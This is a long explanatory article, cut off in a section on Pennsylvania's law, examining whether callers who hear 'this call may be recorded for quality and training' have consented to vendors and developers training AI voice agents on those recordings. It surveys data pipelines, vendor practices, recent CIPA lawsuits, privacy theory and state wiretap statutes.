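# Whether consent to record service calls covers training AI voice agents on them

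## How a recorded service call becomes training data

A recording notice is a company's announcement, at the start of a customer's call, that it may monitor or record the call, usually "for quality" or "for training". Companies have kept such recordings for decades, mainly to check and coach the employees who answer the phone. Some now also use them to build voice agents, which are AI systems that talk with customers by phone and take over some or all of those employees' work. The notice has hardly changed, and callers and companies are arguing in American courts over whether people who heard it and stayed on the line agreed to the new use.

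AT&T plays a typical notice to callers in California: "To ensure quality service, your call may be monitored or recorded." Callers who object are supposed to tell the representative. According to AT&T's *Mandated messages from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC)* (2025), continuing the call counts as consent.

Up to five parties are involved in a recorded call and its later use. The caller hears the notice. The employee who answers generally knows about the recording from the job. The business the caller meant to reach decides what the notice says. It often uses a vendor, an outside company whose software carries, records, analyses or answers its calls. The model developer trains an AI system on the resulting data, and may be the business, the vendor or a company the caller has never dealt with. Neither AT&T's wording nor the stock phrase about "quality assurance and training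 purposes" mentions a vendor or a developer, so a caller cannot tell from the notice that either is involved.

### From call to training set

Suppose a customer calls about a wrong bill. The vendor's software plays the notice, connects the call and saves the audio to a file on a server, often with the customer on one channel and the employee on the other. The steps after that vary. In *Call2Instruct*, Echeverria, de Oliveira and Federson (2026) describe the full automated process they built to turn call-centre recordings into question-and-answer pairs for a language model.

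Their recordings were stored in Amazon's cloud, with the two speakers already on separate channels. Software first reduced the background noise and cut out the recorded menus and messages that play before a person picks up. A recording notice normally plays during that part of the call, so the processed file probably no longer contains it.

Next, the researchers transcribed the recordings with versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which got some words wrong and inserted others where there was silence. Other software corrected some of these errors and replaced names, account numbers and similar details with placeholders. ChatGPT then rewrote each customer's rambling account as a short, direct question. The complaint about the bill might become a one-line question about how to dispute a charge.

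The last stage matched questions to answers. A model converted every question and every employee's reply into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and a search found the replies closest to each question. Because the search covered all the stored replies, one caller's question can be paired with an answer that an employee gave to someone else. Echeverria and colleagues then used the pairs to fine-tune Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples.

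This route keeps only text, and so it teaches a voice agent what to say. Recordings can also improve how well the agent hears.

Most speech recognisers learn from audio sampled 16,000 times a second. A telephone line typically carries half that and adds compression and handset noise. Boonpramuk, Voravuthikunchai and Bunyang (2026), in *Domain-Adaptive ASR for Telephony AI Agents*, measured the effect of this mismatch for Botnoi, a company that sells telephone agents in Thailand and Southeast Asia. Their Thai recogniser got 23.31% of characters wrong on telephone speech. This fell to 9.04% after fine-tuning on a 77-hour telephone collection, with a tenth of it kept for testing. Training on another 104 hours of people reading out names and addresses cut the error rate on that material from 16.98% to 3.78%, but the rate on general telephone speech rose to 10.89%. The test audio came from the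 same collections as the training audio, so the improvement may be smaller on calls from elsewhere.

Botnoi did all this without customer calls. Staff and other internal participants called the live system, hired speakers recorded prompted sentences after being told what the recordings were for, and the team made up the names and addresses. At least for speech recognition, a company can get a large improvement using recordings from people who knew what they were agreeing to.

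Dialogue is harder to stage, because its value lies in what real customers ask and how good employees respond. In *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales*, Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1,000 recordings of outbound sales calls and sorted them by the quality of the salesperson. They drafted a job description from about 40 of the best calls, then extracted product facts, common objections and ways of closing a sale from about 40 more on each sub-topic. They put all of this into a long written instruction, a "playbook", for Google's Gemini model.

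Seven evaluators then scored human and AI calls on 22 criteria without knowing which was which. The AI matched the human agents at introducing itself and explaining the product but did worse at handling objections. The team revised the playbook and fine-tuned the model on 50 question-and-answer pairs and a dozen well-handled objections, after which its scores for objection handling and sales drive rose by roughly 20%. Most of the "cloning" therefore consisted of writing instructions, with very little change to the model itself. Kaewtawee and colleagues note that the same playbook could be used to train human agents, which makes this use of recordings similar to what sales trainers have long done.

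The last thing a model can learn from recorded calls is speaking style, part of which transcripts don't capture. People on the phone interrupt each other and murmur "mm-hm" while the other person is still talking. Moshi, a 2024 speech model that listens and speaks at the same time, learned to do this from audio. According to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), its makers used 7 million hours of general audio, more than 20,000 hours of synthetic dialogue and the 2,000-hour Fisher collection of telephone conversations. Fisher is a research collection and does not consist of service calls, but its use shows why developers want recordings of two-sided phone conversations.

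### Five uses of one recording

A company can use one recording for several purposes. LiveKit, which supplies software for voice agents, says its client telli records calls for compliance, quality assurance and training data. The law may treat those purposes differently, so it helps to separate five things a company can do with the same recording.

The oldest use is coaching staff. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Workers squawk as bosses monitor their telephone 'manners'* (1987), a manager at the C&P telephone company explains that supervisors listened to 30 calls a month for each directory-assistance operator, and 60 for each new one. The supervisor went over the results with the operator at the end of the day. These supervisors listened live, but coaching from a recording works the same way and produces advice for one employee.

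Automated scoring extends this to every call. Software transcribes each conversation and rates the employee's performance. *Why Recent AI-linked Lawsuits Will Impact Your Contact Center* (2024), an article in the trade publication No Jitter, describes how its writer, an analyst, used to hear the notice and imagine that someone reviewed a few calls a month for each agent. Once a company has transcripts of every call, it can also build models that predict a caller's anger, or search the transcripts for the kinds of call that a bot could handle instead of a person. The company can thus go from scoring employees to preparing to replace them without making any new recordings or changing what the caller hears.

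In-house training means using a business's calls to build or tune a voice agent for that business alone, so the business that collected the calls also benefits from the training. The makers of Pipecat, a toolkit for voice agents, say they train models for individual enterprise customers on each customer's own data and on "production agent traces", the records of what the customer's existing AI agents did in live use.

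Vendor training breaks that link, because a vendor uses one client's calls to improve products that it sells to others. Dialpad, which sells business telephone software, trained its DialpadGPT model on more than 5 billion minutes of conversation gathered over five years, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. A year later the company put its collection at over six billion minutes, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). The 2023 figure includes sales, recruiting and conversations between colleagues, so only part of it consists of service calls. Dialpad says on its site that it trained its own model because general models learn mostly from written text, while business conversations are fast, full of jargon and often available only as imperfect transcripts.

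Phonely, which sells AI that answers businesses' phones, is a more recent example and directly involves voice agents. In *Alma vs GPT-5.6 vs GPT-4.1*, the company says that its Alma model draws on more than 10 million real calls and was then fine-tuned on about 3,400 conversation turns that people had reviewed. The method note covers only the fine-tuning, so it is unclear exactly what the 10 million calls contributed.

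In August 2026, Phonely tested Alma on 200 moments from real calls against two OpenAI models that had instructions but no such training. The models differed most in telephone manners. Alma avoided needless thanks in 93.5% of its replies, GPT-5.6 in 73.5% and the older GPT-4.1 in 42.5%. Alma's lead over GPT-5.6 in overall score was small enough to be due to chance, and Phonely acknowledges that a fine-tuned GPT might close the gap in behaviour. All three models followed instructions about equally well. Training on the calls seems to have made Alma briefer and more tactful.

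The company also told SiliconANGLE that Alma keeps learning from live calls by finding where conversations break down and adjusting later responses. When presenting the model, Phonely does not say what the callers were told. Because its product answers the phone itself, many of those conversations presumably had no employee on the line, in which case "training" in a recording notice could hardly refer to coaching employees. Other vendors also face the question of permission. A caller has sued ConverseNow, which takes restaurant orders by phone, over its use of calls.

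The fifth use is sale or licence to an outside AI developer. A data broker told Fortune (2024) that he saw many requests for conversational data such as customer service calls, but that companies were reluctant to sell something so sensitive. Unidata, however, advertises a dataset made up entirely of real customer service calls, which it typically delivers 3 to 10 days after the buyer signs and pays. Other collections are free to download.

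### What "training" first meant

In the notice, "training" originally meant training employees. The records of California's telephone regulator show this well, because it spent decades deciding when a company may listen in on calls.

In 1964 the California Public Utilities Commission opened an inquiry into devices that telephone companies rented to businesses as "service observing and training equipment". A witness for Pacific Telephone testified that the equipment helped businesses train employees and supervise the quality of their service (California Public Utilities Commission, 1965). Pacific had 301 such customers in the state, including airlines, banks, department stores and hospitals, but only eight had a connection for a recorder. For nearly all the others, a supervisor listened during the call, and the only record was what the supervisor remembered or wrote down. The commission's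 lawyers suggested warning outside callers with a recorded message or, failing that, a beep.

Two years later the regulator banned monitoring without notice. The California Public Utilities Commission (1983) restated the reason when it revised the rules: a person who has been warned can decide how much to say. That reasoning works less well for a caller who doesn't know how else their words might be used than for one who thinks a supervisor may be listening.

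Federal rules developed along similar lines. The Federal Communications Commission began requiring a beep on recorded calls in 1947, according to a document in the Reagan Library. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) later allowed recording with consent from everyone on the call, the beep, or a spoken notice at the start. The spoken notice had to be part of the recording, but a clean-up like *Call2Instruct*'s would tend to remove it.

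California's 1983 rules also let telephone companies observe their own service calls for "training and quality control purposes" without the usual notice. Pacific Bell, a telephone company, hired an industrial psychologist to listen to service calls and identify the skills the job required, so that it could redesign its test for applicants. A union official complained that this invaded the privacy of customers and employees. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Order of Dismissal* (1990) found the practice lawful and useful to customers, because it helped management select and train staff.

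The case somewhat resembles current practice, since an outsider studied customers' calls to describe a job. But the psychologist listened only to employees who had volunteered, took notes about tasks, and helped choose people for the work, whereas a voice agent built from the same calls would do the work itself.

"Training" can still mean training staff. AT&T told Californians in October 2025 that telephone companies may still monitor calls without notice if they neither record nor transcribe them, and that this monitoring helps it train "customer representatives, repair technicians, and business staff". *Privacy Advocates Come For Contact Centers*, from the market analysis firm Forrester, says that the standard disclosure has stayed largely the same and no longer gives callers enough context to know what they are consenting to. In *An Expert's View*, from the vendor Verint, the company's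 head of AI and analytics says the familiar line about recording is becoming "one of the most valuable phrases" in business AI because of the stored conversations that follow it.

### Consent, and who decides about the data

Lawyers first classify consent as express or implied. A caller gives express consent by agreeing when an employee asks, "May I record this call?" The law infers implied consent from conduct, such as hearing the notice and continuing to talk. Vonage, an internet telephone company, calls these active and passive consent. The California Public Utilities Commission's General Order 107-B, which came out of the 1983 revision, accepts either express prior consent from all parties or notice by a set method. Companies rely on notice and implied consent for nearly every recorded service call because asking each caller takes time and some would refuse.

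Recording laws also differ in how many people must agree. The federal Wiretap Act requires one-party consent, meaning the agreement of any one participant, unless the purpose of the recording is a crime or a civil wrong. Under that rule, a business can ordinarily record its own service line without the customer's agreement. The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) requires all-party consent, meaning every participant must agree, so a business that records a customer there needs the customer's agreement too. A company that takes calls from the whole country often plays the recording notice to everybody because it cannot easily tell which callers are in an all-party state.

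European data-protection law assigns responsibility by distinguishing between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a shop decides to record its calls so that it can settle complaints, the shop is a controller, and a vendor that stores the recordings and uses them only as the shop instructs is a processor.

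## Three answers and the case for each

Lawyers, companies and scholars give three main answers to the question of whether a recording notice permits AI training. On the broad reading, a caller who hears the notice and stays on the line has agreed to the recording, and the business may use it like any other business record, including to train AI. On the narrow reading, the caller has agreed only to what the notice announced, which is usually that the business itself will listen to the recording for quality or staff training. Supporters of the safeguards approach ask whether the new use is close enough to the original one, whether the company protects the people recorded, and whether those people can refuse, because they consider consent the wrong test.

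Most of the arguments for the broad and narrow readings come from lawsuits under CIPA. The callers in these suits object both to vendors listening during the call and to training afterwards, so some arguments on both sides apply less well to a company that trains on recordings it already holds.

### The broad reading

Google has defended the broad reading against Misael Ambriz, a Verizon customer. Ambriz alleged that Google's contact-centre software monitored his call, transcribed it and suggested replies to the Verizon employee. According to MediaPost's *Google Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant*, Google answered that Ambriz never claimed he was unaware of the recording when he chose to continue the call. In Google's view, he was trying to avoid the effect of his own consent by complaining that nobody told him whose software did the recording.

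This defence assumes that recording laws exist to prevent secret recording, and the text of CIPA gives it some support. Section 632 forbids recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, but that ban does not limit how a lawful recording is later used. Section 631 punishes people for using what they learn from a call. But in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that this part of the section applies only if someone first tapped or intercepted the call unlawfully. A business that records with consent could therefore argue that CIPA does not restrict its later uses of the recording. The California regulator's reasoning that a warned caller can decide how much to say also supports this defence.

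A vendor can share this defence if the law treats the vendor as the business's equipment. Google called its software "the modern equivalent of a tape recorder" and argued that Verizon is allowed to use another company's tools on its own calls. ConverseNow, whose voice agent takes orders for the pizza chain Domino's, described itself as an "extension" of Domino's.

The tape-recorder comparison comes from *Rogers v. Ulrich*, a 1975 California case about a man who taped his own phone call and later played the tape to other people. The court found no violation, because a person on a call always knows that the other party is listening. The case is especially useful to a business that wants to reuse its recordings, since the man also used his tape after the call. But the judge in ConverseNow's case refused, at that early stage, to treat the company as an extension of Domino's, because the caller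 alleged that ConverseNow used her order to improve its own product.

Companies can also argue that training falls within the announced purpose. In Smart Customer Service's *The Patagonia Precedent*, Dan Miller, founder of the analyst firm Opus Research, defends the use of AI on calls to Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company. The vendor's software identifies what callers want, detects when they are upset and monitors the quality of service. Miller sees this as part of what the familiar notice has long described, and contrasts it with passing personal information to advertisers or credit bureaus. By the same reasoning, a voice agent that has learned from old calls how to answer billing questions improves the quality of service for the next caller.

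Miller's examples mostly benefit the business that took the call, so the argument is weaker when a vendor uses Patagonia's calls to improve service for another company, one the caller may never deal with. Still, one court has accepted a similar argument under the federal Wiretap Act. In a suit over calls about dental appointments, Cahoy reports, the court described refining a vendor's AI with call data as "at minimum incidental" to providing the phone service.

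Someone can believe the broad reading is legally correct and still think the notice is poor. Miller calls the usual wording "a pale flavor of disclosure" and hopes vendors will explain specific uses and get explicit consent for them.

According to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025), Google also told the court that it had not used the callers' data to train its AI model and could do so only with permission. That defence would not help a vendor that trains on calls. By June 2026 Google was also relying on fuller disclosure, arguing that Home Depot, Uber, Discover and Verizon had all told callers about their use of outside service providers, according to MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026). That argument answers the complaint about an unannounced listener, but a caller who knows that a provider handles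 the call may still not expect the provider to train on it.

Many service calls also contain little that anyone would want to hide. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed *Lien v. Talkdesk*, a suit over calls to two clothing retailers about things like store hours and purchases. According to Inside Class Actions' *Recording of Customer Service Call Not Private or Personal Enough* (2025), the callers lacked standing because they had not shown the concrete harm that federal courts require. The decision makes such suits harder to bring in federal court, but the judge did not find that the callers had consented.

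### The narrow reading

Most callers who support the narrow reading admit they heard a notice, but they argue that it described something more limited than what the companies did. The accounts below are the callers' allegations, which the companies may dispute.

Michelle Gills called Patagonia in January 2024 and heard that her call "may be recorded for quality training purposes". She sued the company in California that July. *Talkdesk Customer Patagonia Sued Over Its Use of Contact Center AI* (Fisher, 2024) reports that Gills alleges the notice did not disclose that the vendor Talkdesk would have access to the conversation, or how Talkdesk would use it. She claims that Talkdesk used callers' data to improve its own products. According to Syrenis, a company that sells privacy software, her lawyers argue that the wording suggests Patagonia would use the recordings only internally. CX Dive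 reports that they also argue callers reasonably believe they are talking to Patagonia and do not expect anyone else to listen.

Gills's lawyers also call customers' communications a "form of currency", citing a law professor's view that personal information has a large and growing monetary value. If so, the vendor received something valuable that the caller never knowingly offered. Gills sued only Patagonia, although most of her complaint concerns what Talkdesk did. A business can therefore face a suit over its vendor's training even if it never builds a voice agent itself.

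In June 2025 Judy Galanter sued the vendor, Cresta Intelligence, which sells AI tools that assist employees during calls. She accepts that she heard her call might be "monitored or recorded for quality purposes", according to Fisher Phillips' *AI Call-Monitoring Lawsuits Are Heating Up* (2025). She says nobody told her that the business would share the call with an outside AI system for purposes unrelated to quality assurance. Galanter relies on Cresta's ability to train models on calls, so under her theory she would not have to prove that it trained on hers. She seeks $5,000 per call under each of two CIPA provisions on behalf of a group that could include tens of thousands of callers.

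The two notices state purposes that differ by one word. Patagonia could point out that its notice mentioned "training", although "quality training" more naturally describes coaching staff. A defender of Cresta would have to argue that "quality" alone covers model training.

William Terrill was told even less about the purpose of recording when he called T-Mobile in about March 2025. In *Terrill v. Dialpad, Inc*, the complaint they filed for him, Gucovschi, Sair and Leslie (2025) quote the notice as "we care about your experience, so, we may record this call". They argue that he agreed at most to T-Mobile's internal training and quality assurance, and not to AI development or industry reports by its vendor Dialpad. But the notice mentions neither training nor quality assurance, so they have to base that limit on what callers have learned to expect from such messages. That is harder to prove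 than the meaning of explicit wording.

Terrill's lawyers have better evidence about what Dialpad does with calls, because much of it comes from Dialpad. By their account, the company says it trained DialpadGPT on over 10 billion minutes of business conversations and used 1.3 million anonymised calls to train a model that predicts customer satisfaction. Its terms of service also give it a perpetual licence to use audio and transcripts to develop and improve its services. The business grants that licence, and the caller is not a party to it.

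The case closest to voice agents is *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, which a California woman filed in July 2026 after calling a Chipotle restaurant. According to *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026), she alleges that SoundHound's servers received the call before any human greeting and that SoundHound, not the restaurant, answered and transcribed it. She heard a notice that the call "will be recorded". According to *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026), she says the notice left out that an outside AI company would receive the call and use it for its own purposes. She alleges that SoundHound collected her name and credit-card number and kept the information to improve its models.

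Chipotle's notice stated no purpose, so Thompson cannot argue that SoundHound exceeded one. Her case depends instead on showing that SoundHound was listening as more than the restaurant's tool, and she quotes its privacy policy, which describes using conversations to improve its services. She also relies on section 632.7 of CIPA, which covers recordings of mobile and cordless calls whether or not they are confidential. For that claim, she avoids a common defence because she need not show that ordering food was a private matter.

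Four U.S. Bank customers made a similar argument in October 2026 when they sued Pegasystems, whose software transcribes calls and prompts the bank's employees. *Pegasystems class action alleges its AI secretly listened to U.S. Bank calls* (Richards, 2026) describes their claims that they never knew about or agreed to the company's involvement, and that it can use the contents of their calls to train its own AI. They had given out sensitive details such as account numbers, balances and dates of birth. The suit also relies on Massachusetts and Pennsylvania wiretap laws, so the argument is spreading beyond California.

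Terrill's lawyers cite *Ribas v. Clark*, a 1985 California Supreme Court decision, to explain why the listener matters. A woman had asked someone to listen in on a phone call with her ex-husband. The court accepted that anyone who shares private information risks having the other person repeat it. But it treated live listening by an "unannounced second auditor", whether a person or a machine, as a different wrong.

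*Ribas* therefore helps callers most when a vendor's AI processes the conversation as it happens. A business that hands over old recordings months later is closer to someone repeating what they heard, and the court thought speakers already take that risk. Callers who object to training on old recordings must also argue that consent to a recording limits its later use.

Plaintiffs and some industry analysts also argue that a vendor cannot rely on permission from the business. In August 2026, callers suing Google argued that the company needed consent of its own and could not derive it from its clients' policies, according to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026). *The Tip of the Iceberg* (Mitchell, 2024) reports that when Liz Miller, an analyst at Constellation Research, asks vendors how they can treat client data as theirs to train on, they reply,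 "Our customers opt-in". Miller thinks a form the business submitted is not enough, because the people on the recordings have their own right to refuse.

Lawyers who advise companies are cautious too. Fisher Phillips tells businesses not to rely on vague "quality assurance" wording if they or their vendors also train AI on the calls. 8x8's *Contact Center Disclosure Issues in an AI-Driven World*, from a company that sells contact-centre software, proposes a longer notice that mentions outside vendors and AI tools. Both aim to reduce the risk of a lawsuit, so their advice does not mean they think the shorter notice is legally inadequate. Early rulings have largely favoured plaintiffs, according to Saladrigas and colleagues, but Holland & Knight (2026) notes that courts disagree about whether a plaintiff must show that the vendor used the calls for its own purposes or only that it could.

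### Context and free choice

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explains more generally why the listener and purpose matter. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that people expect information to move in ways that suit the setting in which they shared it, even though they don't expect to keep everything secret. A patient expects a doctor to consult a specialist but not to inform the patient's employer. When information moves in a way that breaks the norms of its setting, Nissenbaum calls this a violation of contextual integrity.

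She compares the old flow of information with the new one by asking whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. Suppose a customer tells a phone company that she paid a bill late because she lost her job. If a supervisor hears the recording and coaches the employee, the information stays within the company and serves the customer's request or others like it. If a vendor takes the recording to improve a product for other clients, both the recipient and the terms have changed.

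In-house training is a harder case because the phone company still holds the information and uses it to serve its own customers. The theory therefore supports callers more clearly when they object to a listener they weren't told about than when they object only to an undisclosed purpose. Nissenbaum also allows new flows of information that serve the aims of a setting better than the old ones. A business could argue that quicker and more accurate answers meet that condition. A caller might reply that a service line is also meant to let people speak frankly to the company, and that they will hold back if they expect their words to end up in a commercial product.

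Another philosophical objection is that some callers may not stay on the line voluntarily. Serena Olsaretti, in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), argues that people do not act voluntarily when they do something because they have no acceptable alternative. Someone whose bank card has stopped working abroad may have no other quick way to get help, and hanging up to avoid the recording would leave the problem unsolved. A caller with a question about store hours, by contrast, can usually look them up.

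*New Lawsuit Accuses Genesys of Recording Domestic Violence Hotline Communications Without Permission* (Fisher, 2025) describes a case involving people with much more at stake. The lawsuit accuses the vendor Genesys of recording and analysing communications with the US National Domestic Violence Hotline and using sensitive information for its own purposes. It alleges that people did not consent, not that they were pressured to. But even if the hotline had played a notice, it would be hard to treat a frightened person's decision to keep talking as free agreement to AI training.

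This objection also creates a problem for the narrow reading, because if a caller had no real choice, the consent was defective for the original recording as well as for the training. A longer notice would not help, since the caller would still need the service. A business could offer a real choice by letting callers refuse recording or training and still get help.

### What callers take the notice to mean

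Both sides make claims about what an ordinary caller understands. Gills's lawyers refer to what "reasonable consumers" would learn from the notice, and Google assumes that a caller who knows about the recording knows what matters. Max Ball, an analyst at Forrester, told CX Dive that for many years contact centres listened to only 1% to 2% of the calls they recorded, to check employees' work. He says companies now also use the data to track customers' moods and train bots. The earlier practice may explain why callers would expect only an occasional human reviewer, but Ball's account of the industry is not a survey of callers.

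In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey of just over 1,000 American internet users, 52% wrongly said that when a company posts a privacy policy, this ensures that it keeps all the information it collects on users confidential. People may likewise hear "for quality" as a promise that the business will use the recording for nothing else. This evidence is indirect, because the survey concerned websites, not recorded calls. A direct test would play a typical notice to people and ask who they think will hear the call and what that person or company may do with it.

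Terrill's and Thompson's claims depend heavily on what callers expect, because the notices they heard stated no limit. Google's claim that Ambriz knew about the recording depends less on this, since it could be correct even if most callers misunderstood the recording's purpose.

### The safeguards approach

Some scholars doubt that any notice can secure the informed consent that both the broad and narrow readings assume. The law professor Daniel Solove argues in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that people cannot manage their privacy one decision at a time, because they deal with too many organisations and cannot predict what a company may later learn by combining pieces of information that seem harmless on their own. A caller who heard the notice in 2018 could hardly have considered that the recording might help train a voice agent years later.

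A fuller notice would soon become impractical. Rebecca Wettemann, an analyst at Valoir, warns that a short message about training will not protect companies in California. Mitchell reports that they may also have to tell callers where their data goes and whether another site holds it, which would make the message long and rather off-putting. In Smart Customer Service, Dan Miller already considers a recorded message at the start of one phone call inadequate, because conversations now continue across several channels over time.

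In *Notice and Consent in a World of Big Data* (2013), Fred Cate and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger propose relying less on the individual's decision at the moment of collection and more on holding organisations responsible for how they use data. Solove argues in *Murky Consent* (2024) that most privacy consent is partly a fiction and should give companies only weak permission. Companies would still have duties to respect people's reasonable expectations and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risks.

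European regulators already apply a version of this approach. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, accepted in a December 2024 opinion that a developer can sometimes train an AI model on personal data without consent by relying on a "legitimate interest". One example it gave was a conversational agent that assists users. The developer must show that it needs the data and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. The board suggested protections such as replacing names with codes and letting people opt out before training begins. European law has a separate test for whether a new use of data is compatible with the purpose for which a company collected it. That test considers factors such as the link between the two purposes and the effects on the people concerned.

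For service calls, this approach could reach different results for companies that played the same notice. A bank that removes account numbers and trains a small model to recognise the reasons for calls would have a fairly strong case. A vendor that keeps the original audio and uses it to imitate callers' voices would have a weak one. This difference matters less under the broad and narrow readings, which depend mainly on what the caller heard.

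The main objection is that companies would be judging their own projects. A developer has a reason to find that its new use of the recordings is compatible with the old one and that its safeguards are adequate. The caller might never learn of the decision. Regulators can check some of these judgements, but they would have to find out about the training first.

A right to object also helps only those who can use it. In *Chamberlain v. Granola*, another 2026 case, a woman complains about an AI notetaker that another person used in an online meeting with her. According to Bleicher and Landis, she alleges that on some plans Granola improves its models with anonymised meeting data unless its customer opts out. Other people in the meeting have no Granola account and cannot opt out. Callers are in a similar position when a vendor offers the business an opt-out. For the right to be of much use to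 callers, the business would have to tell them about it, record their objections and pass those to the vendor before training starts.

In the United States, the safeguards approach works better as a proposal for new law than as a defence in a CIPA case. Liability under the statute depends on whether everyone consented to the recording or interception. A vendor that listened without the necessary consent could not excuse itself by showing that it later removed names or offered an opt-out.

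### Where the answers part

Suppose a phone company removes callers' names from its own recordings, then trains a voice agent on them using its own servers. Under the broad reading, the company may do this. Supporters of the narrow reading could disagree among themselves, because callers expected the company to listen to the recordings but may not have expected it to train an agent on them. Under the safeguards approach, the company would have a good case if callers had a real chance to object.

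A vendor might also use the same recordings to improve a voice agent that it sells to other businesses. The broad reading covers this use only if the vendor counts as the phone company's equipment or can rely on the consent the caller gave to the phone company. The narrow reading rules it out because the caller agreed to neither the purpose nor the listener. Under the safeguards approach, the vendor would have to justify a use that is further from the original call and benefits the caller less.

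People disagree about whether consent to a recording limits what a company may do with it afterwards. When a vendor trains AI on the recording, they also disagree about whether the vendor has become a separate listener and whether improving its software is part of providing the phone service. Two further disputes are whether safeguards can replace permission and whether a company that lacks permission can obtain it later by changing its notice or privacy policy.

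## Whether consent to a recording limits its later use

American recording laws mostly set out whose agreement a business needs before it records a call. Few of them separately restrict what the business may do with a recording it made lawfully. The main exceptions are provisions that let a business record without the caller's agreement, but only for certain purposes. Pennsylvania has one that lists "training" as a purpose. Judges have also held that a person can agree to some monitoring without agreeing to all of it, which gives callers another argument that a recording notice has limits.

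### Laws against secret recording

In Washington State, recording a call requires consent from everyone on it. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Intercepting, recording, or divulging private communication*, a business can get that consent by telling the others "in any reasonably effective manner" that it is about to record, as long as the recording includes the announcement. The business does not have to give a reason, and the section does not limit how long it may keep the recording or what it may do with it. Someone who stays on the line after hearing "this call may be recorded for quality" has therefore consented under this law, whether the business later uses the recording to coach an employee or to build a voice agent.

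The section deals with later disclosure only for journalists. A reporter who has express consent, or whose recorder is in plain view, has consent to "record and divulge" the conversation, and the speaker cannot stop publication by withdrawing that consent afterwards. The section forbids only intercepting and recording, so a business that has consent to record does not need more consent under it to reuse the file, although a caller's lawyer might argue from the rule for journalists that the legislature saw recording and disclosure as separate acts that each need permission.

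The Massachusetts statute *Interception of wire and oral communications* makes interception a crime and defines it as secretly hearing or recording a call without prior authority from all the parties. Using the contents of a call is also a crime, but only if the user knows they came from an interception. A business that records a call openly has not intercepted it, so the ban on use does not apply.

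The Supreme Judicial Court, Massachusetts's highest court, applied this definition strictly in *Joseph A. Curtatone v. Barstool Sports, Inc* (2021). Kirk Minihane, who worked for the sports blog Barstool Sports, had failed to get an interview under his own name with Joseph Curtatone, a mayor who had criticised the company. He then posed as a Boston Globe reporter, altered his voice to sound like that reporter and asked for permission to record. The mayor agreed, and Barstool posted the recording online. The court held that there was no violation, even though Minihane had lied about who he was, because the mayor knew throughout that the person on the other end was hearing and recording him.

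This gives a Massachusetts caller little basis to complain about an undisclosed purpose. If a lie about who was recording did not make the recording secret, a vague phrase about quality is unlikely to do so. A caller might have a stronger claim against a vendor that listened live, because the statute also covers secret hearing and the mayor, unlike that caller, knew how many people were on the line. The court also noted that the mayor thought he was speaking on the record to a newspaper, while a bank customer expects more privacy. Neither point helps much if the caller knew about the recording and objects only to the business reusing it.

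Illinois law gives callers a slightly stronger argument. It forbids recording a private conversation "in a surreptitious manner" without everyone's consent, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 098-1142* defines "surreptitious" to include "stealth or deception". A caller could argue that a business deceived her if it said it was recording for quality checks while already planning to train a voice agent on the calls. She would still have to show that leaving out a purpose amounts to deception and that she had not consented to the recording. If the business first thought of training a year later, she would find it hard to argue that it had deceived her when it recorded the call.

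### California's two recording sections

Under section 632 of the California Penal Code, a recording notice can protect a business by showing either that the caller consented or that the call was not confidential. The section does not protect conversations in which the parties can reasonably expect someone to overhear or record them. A business that shows that the call was not confidential does not have to prove what the caller agreed to, so the purpose stated in the notice, such as "for quality", would hardly matter.

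Consent matters more under section 632.7 of the California Penal Code (2023), which protects calls even when they are not confidential. It covers calls between mobile, cordless and landline phones, except those between two landlines. Akin Gump's *California Supreme Court Increases Privacy Protections for Covered Cellular Communications* reports that in 2021 the court applied the section to the people on a call as well as to eavesdroppers. A business therefore needs the customer's consent to record such a call. Like section 632, however, section 632.7 contains no rule about later use of the recording.

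In June 2026 a federal judge excluded a large share of service calls from section 632.7. The customers in *Guerra v. Papa John's* said the pizza chain sent their calls to a call centre run by Cognizant, an outsourcing company, which recorded them without consent. Cognizant's employees took the calls on computers over the internet, using voice over internet protocol (VoIP). According to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge limits California call-recording law to traditional phones* (2026), Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that the section applies only if both ends of the call use a mobile, cordless or landline telephone.

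The customers argued that Cognizant's system was in effect a landline because it had a fixed location and a wired connection. Beeler replied that plugging a network cable into a laptop doesn't make it a telephone. The customers also warned that the ruling would create a loophole. She answered that California's legislature had dealt with internet calls elsewhere and could have mentioned them here. Papa John's and Cognizant won without a trial.

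If other judges agree, many callers could not use section 632.7 to challenge AI training, because a business that doesn't need consent to record under that section can't violate it by exceeding the consent callers gave. A Chipotle customer has sued the voice-agent company SoundHound under the same section, and the ruling could help SoundHound if its servers take calls over the internet. But Beeler's decision does not bind other judges, and it concerns only section 632.7. Section 632 covers confidential conversations by telephone "or other device", so a customer who discusses a debt with her bank may still have a claim under that section even if the call was made over the internet.

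The law firm Loeb & Loeb welcomes the decision, but in *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* it advises companies not to rely mainly on the internet-call defence. It recommends a clear notice that callers cannot skip, played before an employee or vendor joins the line.

### Exemptions tied to a purpose

Pennsylvania normally requires consent from everyone on a call. But paragraph 15 of section 5704 of its criminal code lets a business that does sales or customer service by phone record calls with only one party's consent, which the employee can give. The legislature added the paragraph in February 1998, according to *Exceptions to prohibition of interception and disclosure of communications* (Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes, 2023).

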